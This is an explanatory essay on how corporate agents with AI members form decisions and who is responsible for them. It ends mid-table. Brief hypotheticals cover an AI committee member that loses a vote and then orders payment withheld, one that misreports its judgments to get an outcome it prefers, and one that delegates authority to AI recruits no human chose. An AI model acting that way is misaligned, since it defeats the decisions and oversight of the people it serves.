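# Corporate agents made up of robots and AI systems: how they form decisions and who is responsible for them

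## What corporate agents and AI agents are

A group agent is an organised collective that has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them, such as a church, trade union or political party. Corporate agents, such as companies, courts and ministries, are group agents that work through formal offices and decision procedures. An AI agent is a robot or software system that represents its situation, has goals and acts on them without step-by-step human direction. Philosophers developed the theory of group agents with human members in mind, but companies have since begun to give AI agents work that employees used to do, including making decisions. This raises two questions for the theory: how a corporate agent forms its decisions when some or all of its members are machines, and who is responsible for what it does.

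Supporters and critics of the theory both start from *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. List and Pettit first ask what any agent is, human or not, and then whether a group can be one.

### Three conditions of agency

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, puts the conditions as follows. An agent has

1. representational states, which encode how it takes things to be (its beliefs);
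2. motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its desires or goals);
3. a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

If someone believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and walks there, the belief and the desire together explain the walk. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) treats the three conditions in the 2011 book as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. List later writes that an agent meets "at least" these three, though he lists no fourth.

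The list does not include consciousness, feelings or a human body. As Moen (2021) points out in *Eliminating Group Agency*, it is based on functionalism, the view that a system has a mind because of how it works, regardless of what it is made of.

List and Pettit's book uses a robot as its motivating example of an agent, and Pettit (2023) describes it again in *Five elements of group agency*. The robot's one goal is to keep the objects on a table upright. It scans the table, registers that a bottle is lying on its side, and adjusts its approach and grip to the bottle's size, shape and distance. Bad lighting can mislead it, and it may knock a glass near the edge to the floor. It is still an agent, because agency requires reliability in normal conditions, not perfection. A sunflower that tracks the sun also brings about a result repeatedly, but Pettit denies that it is an agent, because it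 copes only with changes in the angle of the light, and an agent has to keep pursuing its goal across more varied circumstances.

Suppose a company lends money to small businesses. Its board has set two goals, a yearly profit and a ceiling on bad loans. The three loan officers on its credit committee each read an application and vote, and the company has a rule for combining their votes into one decision. When the committee approves a loan to a bakery, the company takes it that the bakery can repay, whatever any one officer thinks, and its payments office sends the money. The company therefore has something that functions as a belief, something that functions as a goal, and a capacity to act on both. It can also fail in the same two ways as the robot. Forged accounts can mislead it, as bad lighting misleads the robot, and its payments office can send the money to the wrong account, as the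 robot can knock over the glass.

An agent needs more than a file and a target to meet the conditions. Moen describes three kinds of rational standard that List and Pettit apply to any agent: its beliefs should fit the evidence, its attitudes should be consistent with one another, and its actions should follow from its attitudes. The lending company would breach the second standard if it held that the bakery can repay and that every applicant who can repay gets a loan, but also that the bakery gets none. How a committee avoids such inconsistency is a problem of aggregation, the step from the members' judgments to the group's.

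These three conditions are easy to meet. The table-top robot meets them, yet nobody would blame it for a broken glass. List distinguishes this "intentional" agency from moral agency, which requires more, so an agent that meets the conditions may still not be fit to be held responsible. He also allows that some machines may not meet even these conditions. He includes robotic floor cleaners and pre-programmed factory robots among systems with limited capacities, and suggests that some of the weaker systems might be best viewed as advanced tools.

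### Dennett's intentional stance

Nobody can observe a company's beliefs directly, so theorists of group agency borrow a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who takes the "intentional stance" towards a thing treats it as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what would be rational given them. This works very well for people, but it is wasted effort for a volcano or the solar system, where physical laws (the "physical stance") work better. Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if the strategy yields many useful predictions about it. The lending company seems to qualify, because someone who knows that its bad loans have reached the ceiling can predict that it will tighten its terms, even without knowing who its officers are.

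People who use the test disagree about what passing it means. Moen takes group-agent realists to hold that being an agent is simply being best interpreted as one. List rejects this as an account of his own view. He holds that meeting the three conditions makes an entity an agent, and that successful interpretation is good evidence that it meets them. He compares the test to the Turing Test, in which a machine has to give answers that an observer cannot tell from a human's, and suggests that an entity that does well on either test will probably do well on the other. The disagreement matters in practice once software takes an officer's seat on the credit committee. If attributing beliefs and goals to the software predicts its votes well, the interpretivist reading counts it as an agent, while on List's reading it might still lack those beliefs and goals.

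### The argument that group agents are real

List uses two premises to argue against reading "the company wants to cut its losses" as shorthand for what some managers want.

The first premise is that we cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without ascribing intentional agency to them. List takes his evidence from the social sciences, where economists apply standard models of rational choice to firms, and "realist" scholars of international relations apply them to states. Scholars modelled the Cold War, for example, as a game between two strategic players. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does.

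The second premise is the general principle that if explaining an entity's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional justification for thinking that the entity really has that property. Philosophers call this principle the naturalistic ontological attitude, on which we should consult our best scientific theories about what exists. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. It follows that we have a provisional justification for taking the agency of those collectives to be real. The justification is provisional because theories change and there may be special reasons for distrusting a particular theory.

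The argument covers only collectives that satisfy the first premise. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not, because treating them as one agent explains nothing further. Groups that merely act jointly do not either. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a child in danger in the water. They share a goal and achieve it as a group, but nothing about the group settles what it would have done if a life raft had been lying on the sand, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One can only guess what plan such helpful people would have chosen. A company, by contrast, has a standing plan for making plans, and it keeps adjusting its attitudes to new circumstances while its staff come and go. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who together provide a public good, because the individuals remain the agents however well they cooperate.

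The members of a corporate agent don't have to agree with each other. The lending company's officers may disagree about every loan, and its directors about whether it should lend to bakeries at all. List doesn't count these disagreements against the company's agency as long as outsiders still need to ascribe agency to the company as a whole to explain what it does.

### The sceptics

Eliminativists about group agency hold that only individuals act and that talk of group agents is at best a useful fiction. The view goes back at least to Hobbes, who thought that a group could speak only through a representative and was an agent "by fiction". In the 1970s, Anthony Quinton called ascriptions of mental states to groups an indirect way of ascribing them to the members. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit sorts such views into three kinds and rejects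 them all. The first treats talk of group agents as a metaphor, the second as a way of referring to an individual or committee that stands for the group, and the third as a modelling device that a full theory of society could drop.

The most careful reply on the sceptics' side is *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023), because it accepts much of what the realists say. Both sides agree that one should attribute no more of a mind to a system than its behaviour requires. Moen also grants that combining the views of consistent members can produce inconsistent group judgments, so a group may have to adopt judgments that few or none of its members hold. He denies that this puts the group in control, because individuals set the agenda and can vote insincerely. Suppose the three officers on the credit committee vote separately on whether an applicant's income is steady and whether the security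 is sufficient, and the company lends only if both points pass. One officer doubts only the security but expects to lose that vote. If a colleague already doubts the income, the first officer can vote against the income too, and the loan fails. The company's record now states that the income is unsteady, which two of the three officers do not believe. Moen argues that to understand this record, one has to look at the officers and what they wanted, rather than treat the company as a rational believer.

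Spiegel (2026) argues in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* that the usefulness of group agents in explanations does not show that they exist. She grants that it is simpler to describe a group as one agent, but regards this as a convenience of description. The laws of thermodynamics are also simpler than an account of each particle in a gas, yet they reduce to statistical mechanics. In her view, there are only individuals who synchronise their intentions, and she thinks that research aided by AI could in principle describe collective behaviour more and more fully in terms of what each individual does.

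List and Pettit agree with the sceptics that a group contains no mysterious extra force. They hold that its attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, meaning that the contributions fix them. But they argue that anyone who looks only at the members will miss patterns in the group's behaviour, much as anyone who looks only at neurons will miss a person's reasons. For example, if all three officers of the lending company resign and are replaced, the company will still tighten its terms when bad loans reach the ceiling, but an explanation based on the first three officers' motives will no longer apply.

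That reply seems sound against Spiegel's analogy, which may even help the realist, since the reduction of thermodynamics did not persuade physicists that gases have no temperature. The two sides disagree about what "indispensable" means. If it means that no individual-level account could ever be given, nobody has shown that for companies. If it means that our best present theories cannot do without the group, as List's appeal to the social sciences suggests, then the first premise looks true for firms and states, and the conclusion holds for as long as the premise does. Moen's objection is harder to set aside, since members who manipulate the vote do make a group less predictable from its official beliefs. It probably shows that group agency comes in degrees, and that a committee has less of it when its members manipulate votes than when they act honestly.

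The objection works only if members care about the outcome and misreport their judgments to get the one they want. Whether an AI agent on a committee has such a preference, and would misreport its judgments because of it, depends on how its developers built and trained it, so what Moen says about human members does not automatically apply. The dispute also matters less for blame than one might expect, because Moen does not deny that it may be right to hold certain groups responsible for what they do.

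### Biological, electronic and social hardware

If agency depends on how a system works, systems made of different materials can have the same kind of agency. List distinguishes three kinds of "hardware": biological in humans and other animals, electronic in robots and other AI systems, and social in group agents. He also suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Rohit Parikh had coined the term "social software" for procedures such as voting systems, which can be understood as computations that people carry out together. Parikh did not have group agents in mind, but List thinks the term extends naturally to them. On this view, the lending company was an artificial intelligence even before it had any computers. Its program is the set of rules about who votes on what, which its officers carry out.

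A company and an AI system both take in information from several sources and combine it. Both have to revise their beliefs as the world changes, and both have to be rational as a whole even if their parts are inconsistent with one another. List also notes a difference. A group agent consists of humans, whereas humans typically only design an AI system and put it into operation, after which it may run with little or no human input.

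A company that seats AI agents on its committees does not fit neatly into this division. Its hardware is still social, in that offices and voting rules hold it together, but some of the parts that occupy the offices are electronic and are now constituents of the company, as its officers were. List expects the boundaries between the kinds of hardware to blur, and mentions "technologically augmented social systems" among the causes.

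### Hybrid agents and the credit committee

A hybrid agent is a group agent in which some or all members are AI agents. It is a mixed group if it has both human and AI members, and an all-AI group if all its members are AI agents. An all-AI group counts as a hybrid, even though it has no human members, because its hardware combines a social structure with electronic members.

Some of the literature uses "hybrid agent" more narrowly. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), discuss "so-called hybrid agents" that human beings and technological artefacts form by acting together. The "so-called" suggests that they took the phrase from others. In their use, a hybrid agent always includes humans. They reject the idea that a robot which is not a moral agent by itself might still bear part of the responsibility as a member of a hybrid agent. *Artificial Intelligence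 and Ethics* uses the term differently, giving as an example people who work together through a digital platform, which could describe a group with no AI agents.

Pettit's definition is stricter than any of these because he describes group agency as something "a number of human beings" exercise when they combine. Taken literally, it rules out all-AI groups and gives the machines in a mixed group no part in its agency. But his table-top robot meets the conditions for being an agent, and he tests a group mainly by whether its organisation lets it pursue its goals across varied circumstances, without specifying what its members are made of. The word "group" therefore does not settle whether the restriction to humans is justified.

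At first, human officers hold all three seats on the lending company's credit committee. One officer retires, and the company gives the seat to an AI agent that reads the same applications and casts a vote with the same weight. The committee now appears to be a mixed group. When an AI agent replaces a second officer, AI agents hold a majority of the votes. When one replaces the third, the committee becomes an all-AI group, but the company remains a mixed group as long as people sit on its board and work in its payments office. The voting rule, the two goals and the name on the loan contracts stay the same throughout, and a bakery that applied for a loan before the first change and again after the last might not notice any difference.

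Machines already make decisions that only people used to make. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) give stock trading and medical diagnosis as examples. But a machine can do much of a company's work without having a vote in what the company decides, so the amount of work it does does not show whether it has anything like a member's role in those decisions.

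## When a machine is a member of a corporate agent and when it is a tool

An officer at the lending company can keep applicants' figures in a spreadsheet. The company can also buy an advisory model that reads each application and recommends an answer, which the officers are free to ignore, or it can give an AI agent one of the three seats on the credit committee. The spreadsheet is plainly a tool. It is less clear whether the AI agent is a member of the company. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), an Institute for Ethics in AI workshop in Oxford, still listed this as an open question.

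Examining a machine's software alone will not settle whether it is a member of a corporate agent or a tool. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, describes modern AI systems as neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents, with unusual combinations of the properties that make up agency. Even a full-blown agent can be an outsider. A surveyor whom a company pays to value a shop has beliefs and goals, but she belongs to her own firm. The same model could advise one lender and hold a seat at another, so whether it is a member must depend partly on the position each company gives it.

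### Sharing the aims or accepting the decisions

The most demanding criterion of membership is that a member shares the group's aims. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller made this idea precise in their analysis of the "we-intention", the intention to do something together. According to *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), their analysis requires each participant to intend the joint action, believe that the others intend it too, and believe that the intention is mutual. On the credit committee, each officer would have to intend that the three of them decide on the bakery's loan together, and believe that the other two share this intention.

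The 2025 paper rejects this test for machines because, it argues, the test presupposes mental representations that AI systems lack. It compares asking a machine to internalise human values to asking a calculator to appreciate the beauty of a formula. The comparison seems too hasty for an AI agent that reads the committee's minutes, predicts how its colleagues will vote and prepares its own files on the assumption that they will prepare theirs. Anyone who accepts the functionalism behind List and Pettit's conditions could say that such an agent has a we-intention. The test is also a poor fit for humans, since an officer who votes only because she is paid to, and does not care whether the committee ever reaches a decision, is still a member of it.

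*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* instead proposes that humans and machines form a collective agent when their goals align, their abilities complement each other and their interaction is stable. These criteria concern how well the whole works together but don't determine who belongs to it. A good scoring model could meet all three, since its developers tuned it to the company's limit on bad loans, it does calculations the officers cannot do, and it works every day. The paper anticipates the objection that its criteria cannot distinguish integration from mere tool use, and answers that some contributions are constitutive of the collective while others are only instrumental. This distinction helps only if we have a further test for which contributions are constitutive, and complementary abilities cannot be that test.

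Stephanie Collins asks less of members than Tuomela and Miller do. Her conditions are for a group that can have duties, and Ferreira (2020), in *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines*, lists them roughly as follows:

1. The group has a procedure of its own that reliably produces consistent decisions, based at least partly on moral considerations, about which goals to pursue and which roles would achieve them.
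2. Agents fill all of those roles.
3. Each of these agents has a systematic influence on the decisions, and the procedure licenses that influence.
4. Each has committed to abide by the decisions unless something overrides the commitment, and they all know this about one another.
5. Each can get enough information about the decisions to abide by them.

The conditions do not require an officer to care about the company's profit. An officer who votes against the bakery, loses, and then helps to draw up the loan contract satisfies the fourth condition, whatever the officer privately wants. The spreadsheet fails the second condition because it is not an agent. The advisory model may have a lot of influence, but it has not committed to anything. An AI agent with a seat could easily satisfy the third and fifth conditions, but it is harder to establish that it can commit to abiding by decisions,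 rather than merely abiding by them.

Ferreira applies these conditions to people who write texts with an algorithm such as GPT-2, an early language model. He argues that such a collective can meet the conditions regardless of how intelligent the algorithm is. Collins's conditions don't specify which capacities a participant needs, and a group usually uses only some of its human members' capacities anyway. A participant doesn't have to be able to design or direct the group's procedure, as long as its activity responds to that procedure.

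Ferreira offers another argument for the same conclusion, for readers who do not want to put algorithms on a par with people. Groups contain material resources as well as people, so one can assess what a group can do as a whole without first sorting its parts into agents and non-agents. He says it does not matter which way one argues, and this is true for his question of whether the collective can be responsible for a text. But the choice determines whether the algorithm is a member with something like an officer's standing or a resource like a desk.

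Ferreira can treat the two as interchangeable because he reads the commitment condition weakly, as requiring only that the procedure successfully guides the participants. The program that sends out the lending company's payments meets this condition because it pays whatever the committee approves, even though it has not committed itself to the committee's decisions. So Ferreira makes a good case that people and algorithms can together form a group agent, but he does not show that the algorithm is one of its members.

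### Agential roles

The philosopher Dylan Brown argues that a system can be a member without being conscious. He starts with the problems facing two alternative views. If every machine that contributes to a group's functioning is a member, then so are simple artefacts such as spreadsheets. But if non-conscious machines can never be members, an organisation that gives more and more of its work to AI systems will end up with almost no members, even though it still makes decisions.

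Brown responds with the idea of an "agential role", a position with the power to create or alter institutional facts that count as the group's own decision or commitment. The lending company's debt of £20,000 to a bakery is an institutional fact, which exists because people recognise certain procedures as creating it. Whoever holds a seat on the credit committee shares the power to create such facts. Brown holds that an AI system in this role can do the functional equivalent of what a human in the role does, even if it lacks knowledge, intentions and moral capacities. On his account, a member is therefore either a person in an institutional role or an AI system in an agential role.

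The account is one of several that explain what institutions do through roles. Gab's *Institutions, Roles, and Agency* argues that an institutional group's actions consist of what its members contribute as they carry out the tasks of their roles. An officer's signature binds the company because of the office, and would not bind it a day after the officer resigned, even if the officer's thoughts and intentions had not changed.

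Brown also argues that machines can perform declarations, which are speech acts that change a social fact, such as "you're hired" or "the loan is approved". His test is whether the machine can change the same social facts as a human speaker could in the same institution. One objection is that declaring requires an intention, which Brown denies. Another is that declaring is governed by norms that do not apply to machines, but Brown replies that AI systems are subject to them. The lending company could certainly hold its AI agent to such norms. If the agent registered an approval without a quorum, the company would declare the approval void, as it would with a human officer.

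Brown's account does not require an AI member to accept anything, so Collins's fourth condition is the obvious basis for an objection. Brown's looser requirement still seems sufficient to explain how a corporate agent forms and carries out decisions. An AI agent that lost a vote and then told the payments office to withhold the money would damage the company's ability to act as one agent, but the company can prevent this by securing reliable compliance through design and supervision instead of a promise. Collins, however, wants groups that can bear moral duties, and for that purpose it may matter whether members understand what they are committing to.

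A more serious problem is that the power to commit a group does not by itself make anyone a member. *Hybrid collective intentionality* (Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello, 2020) describes a company that retains a law firm to respond to any legal trouble on its behalf. The firm's stance is the company's stance, even if the matter is too complicated for anyone in the company to understand. The lawyers can commit the company, but they are not members of it. Even a device as simple as a ticket machine has the same power, since it commits the railway to carry a passenger every time it sells a ticket.

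Two further requirements would exclude these cases. The holder of the role must itself be an agent, which excludes the ticket machine, and the role must be part of the organisation's own structure, which excludes the law firm. An AI agent with a seat on the credit committee meets both requirements if it satisfies List and Pettit's three conditions.

Under Brown's disjunction, the lending company's human receptionist is a member, because a person needs only an institutional role, but a robot that does exactly the same job is not, because it cannot commit the company to anything. This is in tension with an argument that relies on machines and humans being functionally equivalent in the same role. Requiring everyone to have the power to commit the company would remove the asymmetry, but then most of its employees would no longer be members.

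### Extended agents

People and machines can also combine without forming a group. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that external devices can be part of a person's memories and beliefs. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) considers devices of this kind that use AI. One of its examples is a taxi driver who has learnt a city through a navigation app. She always has the app on, does not question it while things seem to be going well, and could hardly find her way without it. The driver and the app form a single extended agent.

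Telakivi and colleagues take their notation from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold. A person A and a device E form an extended agent, A[E], whereas a collective agent, A+E, is made up of two agents who act together. In A[E], the person and the device together are autonomous but the device alone is not, so the driver does not collaborate with her app. A delivery robot, which is autonomous, would not qualify as an "extender". Telakivi and colleagues add that a device can play a part in someone's thinking without being part of the agent. To judge whether it is part of the agent, one has to ask, among other things, whether the person is in control or the device is manipulating her.

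Hanson (2008), in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, uses the term more broadly, for any agency made up of human and nonhuman elements. He proposes that moral responsibility for an action belongs to the whole extended agency, because he considers it a kind of causal responsibility. It is hard to see where such an agency would end. The credit committee's software, the software's developers and the bakery's accountant all help cause the committee's decisions, but most of these are not parts of the lending company on any ordinary view.

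The number of agents is different under the narrower notion than under the one that applies to hybrid agents. Suppose the three officers are all human and one of them works with an AI extender. There are three members, and four agents if the committee itself is counted. If the company then creates a fourth seat for an AI agent, there are four members and five agents. If the AI agent instead takes the seat of an officer who retires, the number of agents stays at four. If all three human officers depend on copies of the same extender, there are still three members with three votes, but their opinions may not be independent.

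A fairly good practical test of whether a machine is a member or a tool is whether it can still vote when someone else is away. When the officer with the extender goes on holiday, nobody casts that officer's vote, which suggests that the extender is a tool. An AI agent with its own seat can still vote when any of its colleagues is away, which suggests that it is a member.

### Four cases on the credit committee

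Suppose the advisory model gives every applicant a score, and for two years the officers, though free to depart from it, have approved everyone above 600 and refused everyone else. Ferreira, drawing on Kirsten Martin's work on algorithms and accountability, says such a habit can form because organisations become less willing to accept the delays of second-guessing an algorithm as they rely on it more.

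It seems better to treat the score as part of the company's decision procedure than to treat the model as the company's most powerful member, even though an outsider could now predict the company's decisions from the score alone. Majority rule also settles which loans go through, but it is not a member of the committee. If the board made the score binding, the officers would be carrying out a policy that the board had chosen. This view is harder to defend if the model keeps revising its own standards, because the board has then not chosen the policy in any detail.

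An AI agent with a vote has a much stronger claim to membership. It contributes a judgment to the procedure, and the company treats that judgment as it treats an officer's. No single vote commits the company, so the "power to commit" has to include a share in a joint power. Otherwise human officers would not count as members either, and an officer would stop being a member whenever the others outvoted him. The way the vote is recorded could undermine the AI agent's claim. If an employee reads its recommendation and may enter a different vote, the vote is the employee's and the AI agent only advises. The AI agent still has the vote if the employee must enter whatever it recommends.

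Now suppose that the officers vote as before but the AI agent can block any loan they approve. The three officers can vote in eight ways, four of which produce a majority in favour. If every combination of the officers' votes and the AI agent's choice is equally likely, the AI agent decides the outcome in half of all cases. An officer decides it only when the other two disagree with each other and the AI agent does not object, which happens in a quarter of cases. By this measure, the AI agent has twice the power of any officer.

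This kind of power is still not enough to make a machine a member. Brouwer and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Brian Epstein, in which the board of the Massachusetts transport authority can decide on subway fares only after its "parliamentarian", who is not on the board, has gavelled it into session. If the lending company's AI agent only checks that a quorum voted and that the papers are complete, it resembles the parliamentarian. If it blocks loans because it predicts the bakery will fail, it is judging the same question as the officers, and its refusals are the company's refusals. It then looks like a member with an unusual mandate, because it can commit the company to refusing a loan but not to making one.

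The last case is an AI agent that holds a seat and recruits other AI agents to do parts of the work. One might check the accounts and another the value of the security. As long as they only report to the AI agent that recruited them, their relation to the committee is like that of an officer's assistants. They have no vote, and the human officers may not know that they exist, so the mutual knowledge in Collins's fourth condition is missing. The committee still has three members. But if the company allowed the AI agent to pass on its authority, for example by letting a recruit approve loans below £5,000, that recruit would have a role with power to commit the company. The company would then have a new member that no human chose. A company that wants to know who its members are therefore has to decide in advance whether its AI agents may pass on their authority.

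### AI systems with seats on boards

Companies have announced a number of AI appointments to their boards, but the powers that come with these positions differ greatly. In 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created the board position of "AI Observer" for Aiden Insight, a product of the technology company G42. According to Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, the system follows discussions as they happen, picks out themes and offers analysis and recommendations. Fergana News notes that it has no vote, and it is an adviser by any of the criteria above. The same is true of a humanoid robot that the American firm Realbotix appointed as an adviser to its board.

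Fergana News also reports that in 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm, gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investment decisions alongside its other board members. If so, VITAL shared the power to commit the firm to investments. But the account is brief, was written more than a decade later, and does not establish what legal standing the vote had or whether VITAL was an agent at all.

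SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, is far better documented. Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, and the government, its only shareholder, put SKAI on the fund's board in September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" that can vote and that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. The board decides by simple majority. When all eight members vote, a proposal needs five votes, so SKAI's vote decides the outcome only when exactly four of the other seven members are in favour. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would still make the decisions, and that outsiders would never learn how those people worded SKAI's prompts.

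At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers in the first nine months of the year totaled 721 billion tenge, 75% more than in the same months of 2024. This is an analyst's work, but the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) also describes SKAI as able to generate recommendations and decisions on every agenda item. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report, records that SKAI attended six of seven meetings in 2025, but its attendance table does not show how SKAI voted. SKAI is not listed as a member of the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee, which do much of the board's preparatory work.

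The fund and its partners describe SKAI inconsistently. Ospanov cites a stock exchange filing reporting SKAI's election as an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, in the fund's sustainability report, counts SKAI among eight board members, but the four independent directors it names are all human. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document for Kazakhstan's state railway company, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* presents SKAI as a platform that the fund has used in the board's work since September 2025, under a strategy that treats AI as a practical tool.

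Brouwer and colleagues consider a distinction that would make sense of this. An institution can perhaps stipulate who its members are, while membership of the collective agent depends on who actually helps to form its attitudes. SKAI is a member by stipulation if the stipulation is valid, though Ospanov points out that Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors. Whether SKAI also belongs to the collective agent depends on what happens to its vote. Ospanov observes that people have to upload SKAI's documents, configure its part in meetings and perhaps sign its ballots when the board votes in writing, as it did at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. If those people pass on SKAI's output unchanged and the board counts it, SKAI has a real share in the fund's decisions, but if they can amend the output, the vote is theirs.

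## How group attitudes are formed when the members are machines

After a company chooses the members of its credit committee, it still needs an aggregation procedure, a rule that turns their judgments into the company's own. Majority voting on every question, the obvious choice, can leave the company with contradictory beliefs even when each member's beliefs are consistent. Replacing the members with machines does not remove this problem.

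### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the lending company grants a loan if and only if the applicant has a verified income and adequate collateral (property the company can seize if the borrower stops paying). Members A, B and C judge a bakery's application. A finds that the bakery meets both conditions, B finds that it meets only the income condition, and C finds that it meets only the collateral condition.

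| | Income verified? | Collateral adequate? | Grant the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member has applied the company's rule correctly. But if the company adopts the majority view on all three questions, it believes that the bakery meets both requirements, that anyone who meets both should get a loan, and that the bakery should not get one.

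List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, credits the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager with finding that a court's verdict can depend on which questions its judges vote on. In their 1986 example, three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if he had a contractual duty not to do something and did it anyway. A vote on each of those two points can make him liable when a direct vote on liability would clear him. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion. Such a group sometimes cannot both follow its members on every question and be rational as a whole.

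Majority voting is safe when the only conflict to avoid is between a proposition and its negation, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to hold both views. Three majorities need not have any member in common. As List explains, majority judgments can therefore conflict once the questions include three or more propositions that are inconsistent together but consistent if any one is dropped. On the credit committee, these are "the income is verified", "the collateral is adequate" and "the company should not grant the loan".

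### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that a cleverer procedure than majority voting would solve this. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping the members' judgments among them makes no difference to the result, so no member has special weight.
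- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that same proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are always rational too.

A set of judgments is rational in this sense if it is complete (for every proposition on the list, it includes either the proposition or its negation), consistent (it never includes both) and deductively closed (it includes every proposition on the list that follows from the others it includes). The theorem holds for any group of two or more members whose list contains at least two separate propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction. The credit committee has such a list because the company's rule makes "grant the loan" equivalent to "the income is verified and the collateral is adequate".

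The bakery's application is enough to prove the theorem for three members. Anonymity means that a procedure can use only the number of members who accept a proposition. Systematicity means that equal numbers must lead to equal results. Exactly two members accept each of three propositions: that the income is verified, that the collateral is adequate, and that the company should not grant the loan. So the company has to accept all three or none.

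Collective rationality fails whether the company accepts all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that it should grant the loan, because it has not accepted the opposite. But that implies that the income is verified, which the company has also not accepted.

List and Pettit extend the proof to larger odd-numbered committees by adding members in pairs. One member of each pair accepts both premises and the other accepts neither, so the three counts stay equal. For even-numbered committees, they use a case in which half the members favour the conclusion and half oppose it. The argument does not depend on majority voting, so requiring two-thirds of the votes, or all of them, does not avoid the result.

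### The ways out

To avoid the dilemma, a group has to give up at least part of one condition. List and Pettit consider six ways of doing this and quickly reject two. A group could give up consistency, or it could refuse to draw the conclusions that follow from its own judgments, but either would make its beliefs too irrational to guide its actions.

Giving up completeness is more reasonable. The company could accept a proposition only if a large enough supermajority does. If there are k questions and each member is consistent, the group will be consistent too as long as the threshold is more than (k − 1)/k of the members. Fewer than 1/k of them then reject any one accepted proposition, so even if different members reject each one, at least one member accepts them all. The credit committee has three questions, so it needs more than two-thirds, which on a committee of three means unanimity.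 But A, B and C are not unanimous on any of the questions, so the committee would reach no decision. A lender could treat that as a refusal, but then any member could block any loan.

The company could easily give up anonymity by letting one member decide everything, or only the cases in which the majority's views conflict. List and Pettit think that many organisations already work roughly like this: directors keep the organisation's position coherent, and shareholders can overrule them.

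The condition of universal domain can be dropped if the members' disagreements follow a certain pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the problem disappears under unidimensional alignment, which holds when the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every proposition, so the group is as rational as that member. A, B and C cannot be lined up in this way. C alone rejects the income, B alone rejects the collateral and A alone wants to grant the loan, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has room for only two of them. If C also rejected the collateral, the order A, B, C would work, and the company would share B's view that the income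 is fine but the collateral is not.

If the company gives up systematicity, it can treat premises and conclusions differently. Under premise-based voting, the members vote on the income and the collateral, and the company derives its decision on the loan from the results. The bakery gets its loan even though two of the three members oppose it. This method requires that the premises be logically independent and that the members agree on which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit warn that they may not agree, because someone who is sure that a conclusion is false can reasonably take that as a reason to doubt a premise. Under conclusion-based voting, the members vote only on the loan. The company would then refuse the bakery, but it would have no view of its own on whether the income or the collateral was the problem.

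Groups often have to give some propositions priority even if they never chose to, because they make their judgments at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it turns in September to the rest of the budget, its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. If the lending company likewise treats its earlier judgments as binding, the result for the bakery depends on which question comes last:

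| Question settled last | Majority's earlier judgments | What the company must then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The loan | income verified, collateral adequate | grant the loan |
| The collateral | income verified, no loan | the collateral is inadequate |
| The income | collateral adequate, no loan | the income is not verified |

In each case, the company's conclusion on the last question contradicts the majority's view. Whoever sets the agenda therefore has some control over what the company believes, without casting a vote.

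For a lender, premise-based voting is probably the best of these options, because the company's own rule identifies the premises and the company can cite them to explain its decisions. The method's known weakness is that a member who cares only about the loan decision can misreport a judgment on a premise. Moen raised this problem as an objection to group agency.

### A loan that every member rejects

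Premise-based voting can also produce a decision that no member supports. List and Pettit show this with the employees of a company they own, who are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They will give it up only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. The same can happen on the credit committee if the company adds a third requirement, that the applicant has a sound business plan.

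| | Income verified? | Collateral adequate? | Plan sound? | Grant the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
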